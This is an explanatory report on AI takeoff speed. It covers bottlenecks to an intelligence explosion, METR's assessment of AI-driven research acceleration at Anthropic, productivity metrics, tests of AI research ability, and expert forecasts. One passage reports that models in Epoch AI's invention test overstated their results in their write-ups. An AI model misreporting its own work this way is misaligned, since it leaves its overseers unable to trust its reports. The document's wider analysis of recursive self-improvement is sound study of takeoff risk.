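Nobody has measured σ for AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation based on how capital has replaced labour in the wider economy. A 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues discuss, shows that an explosion can happen in principle despite such bottlenecks, as long as automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Whether it will advance that quickly depends on which tasks prove hardest, and there are no data on that yet.

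### Long training runs

The largest training runs take three months or more. If each generation of AI needs a training run that long, about four generations fit into a year, no matter how capable the researchers are. To make ten years of progress in that year, each generation would have to add two and a half years of progress.

Long training runs could therefore make takeoff less continuous as well as slower. Ord warns that with larger jumps between models, people would miss the warning signs they might have seen in weaker models.

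Companies can get around the problem by improving a model after its main training run, for example by giving it better tools or training it further on particular tasks, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run. A company that needs only a quarter of the computing to reach the same level can finish in about three weeks instead of three months, if it forgoes a more capable model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go. Ord's argument implies that there must be some minimum time, but it might be a few days.

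### Scarce data

Language models are trained mostly on text that people wrote, and the supply of new text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Ho and Whitfill add that if most past gains in software came from better data, an explosion driven by new algorithms is less likely.

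In mathematics and programming, developers have largely got around the shortage with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check which of a model's attempts worked. This method suits AI research quite well but suits biology less, because biological experiments give slower and less clear results.

Data might therefore limit the breadth of an explosion more than its speed. Chan and colleagues think society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it did so in general. But such an AI might find ways to learn from much less data.

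### The most useful measurement

In Tadepalli's simulations, the most valuable thing to know is how quickly the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling, leaving out the effect of better chips. Learning this rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a lasting acceleration happens, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

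Estimates of this number differ more than tenfold. One, based on what companies charge to run open models, is that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, is about 9 percent a year. The price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate from open models, although it covers only about a year and a half and excludes the leading companies' best systems.

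A leading company could estimate r much better with records it probably already has. Every few months, it could calculate the least computing power its newest models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks to the same standard. To estimate r from the results, it would also have to report how much its research effort had grown.

This ranking applies only to the inputs in Tadepalli's model, which leaves out computing power for experiments. If experiments are irreplaceable, even very fast gains in efficiency won't produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers. They also suggest checking whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test needs enough chips to train a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

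## Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research

When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was advancing "drastically faster", METR researchers were already at Anthropic trying to measure the change. They studied the company's records and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

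Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, it neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

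The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could plot released and unreleased models together. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

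The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

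METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The 80 percent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

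### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable worry for anyone who fears a race, but a company would also have commercial reasons to withhold such information. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

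Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reasons to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not looking to confirm its own forecast. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. But METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to get similar access again, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

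In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called a speed-up of more than twofold "plausible". METR, which was willing to contradict the company, calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

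The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold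 for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### More code, more work and faster progress

The companies' own figures are often much larger than two because they measure things such as the amount of code written, rather than progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an October securities filing, Anthropic put these figures at over 90 percent of code for September and over 45 times as much code per engineer for the third quarter.

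Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The later figure is a stronger reason for caution, because code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, but nobody at Anthropic or METR has reported an increase close to that in how fast models improve.

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September post, it put the share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so their accuracy depends on how well those models judge who led a piece of work. Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster the research was going.

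OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents (Fortune, 2026). At the 90th percentile the figure was about $7,500 a day, roughly double the level five weeks earlier (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). These costs mainly show that researchers find the agents worth using. In November OpenAI published a second report that separates inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as code, experiments and the company's score on a capabilities index.

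More code can lead to more finished research, and more research can lead to better models, but much of the gain can disappear at each step. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and five for everything else. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes half a week, and the project takes five and a half weeks. The whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the speed-up is

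1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes up half of research time, even instant coding could only double the speed of research. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and because staff using the new models come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

The example assumes that the project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers can change the mix, for instance by running five quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Kwa (2026), in a note giving his own view and not METR's, uses the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much this helps. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, they could at most have doubled their code. Since they wrote eight times as much, they must have been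 substituting code for other work or writing a lot of code that wasn't worth much.

Kwa's simplest model gives coding and other work equal weight, so eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. This figure barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. But researchers also have to share a limited number of chips for experiments, so Kwa uses a rule of thumb in which overall research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55. That turns 2.8 into about 1.8, so an eightfold increase in code is consistent with research speed that has not yet doubled.

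| What increased at Anthropic | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Anthropic's records |
| Code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times | Anthropic's records |
| Researcher output, second quarter of 2026 | About 2.8 times | Kwa's model, from the eightfold rise in code |
| Speed of research overall, second quarter of 2026 | About 1.8 times | The same model, allowing for limited chips |
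| Speed at which models improve, October 2026 | About 2 times | METR's judgement |

All of Kwa's figures would be lower if AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. In a trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Assuming a factor of 1.83, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researchers produce roughly twice their old output in Kwa's more detailed model. He also describes colleagues at METR making things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project.

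The estimate was also steady across assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, but only because of a mathematical coincidence that holds when code rises about sevenfold or eightfold. For a 45-fold rise, Kwa's formula implies that researchers are anywhere from 3.7 to 12 times as productive, depending on that assumption. Lines of code have therefore become less informative about research as their number has grown.

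### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubling back to the researchers. Part of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power, and that part has not sped up. Suppose software and computing each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must become three times as fast. If software had accounted for two thirds of past progress, software progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast.

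Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra reasons that if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a software speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this estimate because ideas get harder to find, and a company that moves faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Her final estimate is that researchers are perhaps ten times as fast, though she calls the number very uncertain.

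Kwa estimated that research would double in speed if researchers became only 3.5 times as fast. The two estimates differ mostly because Cotra allows for training compute. If software progress must triple, Kwa's rule also requires researchers to be about seven times as fast. On both estimates, a doubling in the pace of progress may reflect a much larger increase in researchers' speed, but the size of that increase depends heavily on untested assumptions.

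Anthropic's staff seem to agree with Cotra. In informal Slack polls in October, answered with emoji, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer had been about four times as much output. METR rightly treated the October polls as very loose evidence. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

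People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR (2026) later repeated the trial with newer tools. With AI, developers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time and newly recruited ones 4 percent less, but both results are also consistent with no change. Both estimates probably understate the gain, because some developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. People who know about the original trial may be more careful about such estimates. In a survey on AI and the value of people's work (METR, 2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group studied.

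### Tests of research ability

Companies can also give an AI a research task and measure how well it does. After each release, Anthropic asks its model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic advises against treating these results as real gains in training speed, because they depend on how inefficient the starting program is.

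In another test, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

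Models' ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time, so the models are not yet a good replacement for a researcher who is doing well.

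Models have done worse in outside tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's figures that rely on Claude as the judge, including the figure that Claude led 26 percent of research.

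In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are very few, and those researchers may be stricter than other judges would be. Still, the result is consistent with Epoch AI's, where the agents could also run the experiments but didn't get the research right.

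Newer models did better on Epoch AI's task but did not fully solve it. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores can't show whether they have become better at inventing methods. The scores do suggest that a model can have the right idea and still fail to make it work.

These failures are good evidence that the models Epoch AI and Kirgis tested could not have taken over AI research. They are much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because AI can double the pace of research while people still supply the ideas. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff reported "signs of life". Anthropic argues that inventions on the scale of the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.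 If so, AI could speed up most of the work well before it passes a test like Epoch AI's.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so if Anthropic used to improve unusually slowly, its recent speedup would look larger. The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, soon after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of the same technique a year later, in which case each company has sped up once. The leading models are not improving at about four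 times the original rate, as they should be if AI coding agents had then doubled the pace again.

The objection explains the timing well, and METR agrees that factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why progress was still fast in October 2026, which METR mostly credits to AI. METR's reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. Which explanation is right matters a lot for planning, because a late benefit from one technique would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, while help from AI could grow with each new model.

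Steady trends can also look like acceleration when they are combined. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the combined rate rose mainly because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Similarly, the best available model can seem to improve faster because a faster-moving company has taken the lead.

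Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope and found that this also fits well. In that fit, the pace after the jump is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier pace. This is still a large acceleration, but smaller than METR's, because the jump accounts for some of the gain.

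### A faster pace or a rising one

Doubling the pace once has limited consequences, but a pace that keeps rising could lead to an intelligence explosion if the returns to research stay high enough. To distinguish between these cases, Epoch AI fits several shapes to the same scores, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and steepening curves. With about a year of data since Anthropic's pace changed, several of these shapes fit.

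A steady pace and a rapidly rising one would have left almost the same record of Anthropic's progress in the year from October 2025. If Anthropic had moved at exactly twice its old pace throughout, it would have made two years of progress in that year. It would have made the same total if it had begun at 1.5 times the old pace and risen steadily to 2.5 times. The two paths are furthest apart in April 2026, when the rising one is behind by a month and a half of progress at the old pace. AECI rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration, so this gap is about 2 points. But dprkay points out two pairs of scores on METR's graph, probably from versions of the same underlying model, that differ by almost as much (1.6 or 1.7 points).

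dprkay's own guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. The newest internal models are some evidence for this, since Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But two or three unusually good models would have the same effect. The index itself may also hide a rising pace, because researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, which could keep the scores close to a straight line.

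Cotra gives a theoretical reason to think AI's contribution is still growing, even if the pace is not. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up a doubled pace, and Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. If the pace has stayed doubled, AI must therefore be helping more each month. This makes a steady pace less reassuring, but the pace won't necessarily rise, because the extra help may only offset the extra difficulty. A better model may also take several months after researchers get it to affect the next one, in which case the October figures don't yet include the full benefit of the models in use that month.

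The evidence suggests that Anthropic's progress has sped up, probably by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and that AI is now responsible for much of this. It is unclear whether the pace is still rising. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. More data should soon help show whether the pace is rising. If the two invented paths continued, the rising one would be about 6 points ahead by April 2027. METR could probably detect that gap if it still had access and the benchmarks were still hard enough to separate the models.

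## Surveys, forecasts and how earlier forecasts have fared

It will take months to find out whether the pace at Anthropic is still rising, and until then planners have to rely on forecasts. Nearly all published forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive, and few cover how fast it will improve after that.

### What surveys have asked about speed

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is the largest survey of AI researchers to ask about both timelines and takeoff speed. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered questions nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116.

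A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the added need for economic deployment, but deployment alone seems very unlikely to take 69 years. They also report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Each participant in the survey answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One question presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. A little over half of those who answered it gave the argument about even odds or better of being broadly correct.

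The other two questions asked participants to assume that human-level machines exist and estimate what would follow within 2 years and within 30. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 2 years, and an 80 percent chance within 30. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the median estimates were 10 and 60 percent. The typical researcher in 2022 therefore expected takeoff to take well over two years and quite possibly decades, which is slow even by Bostrom's definition.

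These answers are now mostly of historical interest. In a newer survey of more than 1,000 researchers, from December 2024, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, Todd reports. An OpenAI model solved one in September 2026. Because that median forecast was about 28 years too late, researchers' forecasts of what happens after AI reaches human level may also be far off.

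METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about acceleration more directly in a pilot with 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems achieved various hypothetical test results. Such forecasts could help planners decide in advance how to respond to a worrying result, but 18 people are too few to represent expert opinion.

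More than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Some may fear a fast takeoff, but people who expect a slow and dangerous one could give the same answer.

### AI 2027 and its successors

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts both arrival and speed by dividing the transition into milestones and estimating the time between them. Its main milestones are now:

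- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI can replace all of a company's human researchers.
- **Top-expert AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

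In the original scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but many readers took it as their central forecast. Someone can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the others' medians ran from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

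In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for ideas getting harder to find, so an AI that doubled the pace of software progress would have kept it doubled for ever. About one year each came from slower growth in chips and staff, the computing power that experiments need, and revised estimates of other inputs.

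The new model also predicted a slower takeoff, mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of AI going from automated coder to superintelligence at 30 percent in under a year and 60 percent in under three years.

The forecast dates then moved closer again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecast for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, largely because AI was completing longer programming tasks than they had expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly further in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, gave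 even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

| Date of forecast | Arrival | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | All coding automated in 2027 | Superintelligence within the same year |
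| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | Superintelligence within one year: 30 percent; within three: 60 percent (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) | Top-expert AI also about 1.5 years sooner, so the gap hardly changed |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Top-expert AI before 2028: 35 to 65 percent |

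Forecasts of both arrival dates and takeoff speed changed in December 2025, but in April only the arrival dates changed much. The November dates imply a fast takeoff, with about six months between the AI researcher's arrival in mid-2027 and even odds of top-expert AI by the end of that year. This is a rough estimate, because subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median time between the two events.

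The December 2025 simulations also bear on Altman's claim that an early AGI would make takeoff slower. AI's growing skill at research produced a feedback loop at least as strong as the one assumed for *AI 2027* in 17 percent of all simulations, and in 35 percent of those in which AI automated coding by 2027. Short timelines therefore went with faster takeoffs, because an AI that improves quickly at coding probably also improves quickly at research. But Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this. He thought takeoff might be extremely fast on long timelines because so much computing power would have accumulated by then, which is Altman's overhang argument.

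### Was the November update too large?

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Few simulations matched, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration factor of only 1.3, so the February 2027 date depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are less sensitive to the model's assumptions, but most also rely on recent data from Anthropic.

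Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely and doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments had grown at twice the usual rate, that alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also finds the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. The true figure is probably higher, because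 the question covered only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. He thinks many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that some then went too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year is also lower than most of the AI Futures Project's range, although the milestones and dates differ slightly.

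### Why an expert panel gives 2050

A much larger panel gives far later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent.

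The difference in milestones explains some of the gap. By the panel's definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the people it replaces. A single profession that is hard to automate could therefore delay AGI by years. In 2027, an AI that did all of Anthropic's research but couldn't run a trial or edit a film would count as a superhuman AI researcher without qualifying as AGI.

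Top-expert AI is a fairer comparison, though in one way it is harder to achieve because it must match the best experts, not just the 90th percentile. Price and availability might add a few years but are unlikely to add twenty. Asking when most panelists will agree that AGI exists could also make the forecast date later if some of them are slow to accept it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the panel after critics found that it had misinterpreted a similar question about panelists' future opinions.

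The difference in polling dates explains less of the gap. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before the AI Futures Project's November update, but Kokotajlo and Lifland were already far from the panel that April, when they put the automated coder in 2028 and 2030 respectively. Even if the panel had since moved by two or three years, its median would still be in the late 2040s. Most of the gap probably reflects a real disagreement about how quickly skill at programming and AI research leads to skill at everything else.

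The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that it may underestimate the pace of AI progress. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert expected an increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours. This is evidence for shorter timelines in programming, but only weak evidence about lawyers' or film editors' jobs. The panel's AGI dates are also not evidence about takeoff speed.

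### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed a great deal within a few months. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months.

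Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI can prove theorems but has shown little ability to ask deep questions or find new fields of study. Patel answers that the model solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

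He thinks AI research suits such a system even better. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of proofs has limited value to them unless it leads to new concepts. AI companies mostly want to know which training method produces a better model, and they can find out by testing. Patel also reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If progress often comes from combining existing ideas, a tireless AI that has read everything could make a lot of progress.

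A reader who uses AI at work objected that he saw nothing like this. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, but his forecast doesn't depend on current models doing those jobs. He expects AI researchers to make about six years' worth of progress, as much as between GPT-3 and GPT-6, in one year, and the resulting systems to be much more general.

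Another critic, Cindy Wu, said the hard part is defining a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel suggested measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether it could work out general relativity after training only on texts written before 1700. He added that advances in AI tend to spread from one task to others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for writing and images.

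Patel's answer is good for the first stage of his forecast, because prediction of unseen text is easy to measure and companies have improved it for years. But a model can get better at predicting legal documents without learning how to win a difficult client's trust, and nobody has an equally quick test for that skill. His other measures are closer to general intelligence but harder to use for training.

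Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel had paid for a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. AI researchers can't invent facts about law or biology, but most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it better and generating text with models, which machine learning specialists can do without knowing much about other fields. The finding therefore supports Wu less than it first appears to. The study covers the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and its findings may not apply to later training for particular jobs.

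In Epoch AI's test, the models failed to match a training method that people had recently invented, which is evidence against Patel's comparison with mathematics. The test was closer to real AI research than proving theorems is, but it covered only one invention, while Patel expects progress to come from an enormous number of attempts.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What the leaders expected in six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

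| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
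| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4 percent (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were well above average, so most other forecasters underestimated the results by even more. But Todd's forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 now looks too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment.

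Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and the faster trend continued, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that test scores tend to grow by multiples at first, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

If most forecasters made the first mistake, their misses are closer to one shared error than to dozens of independent ones. Someone who happened to believe in the new trend would have beaten nearly everyone without knowing anything special about AI. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will also look more skilled than they are after eighteen months of unusually fast progress.

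### Does a good record carry over to takeoff?

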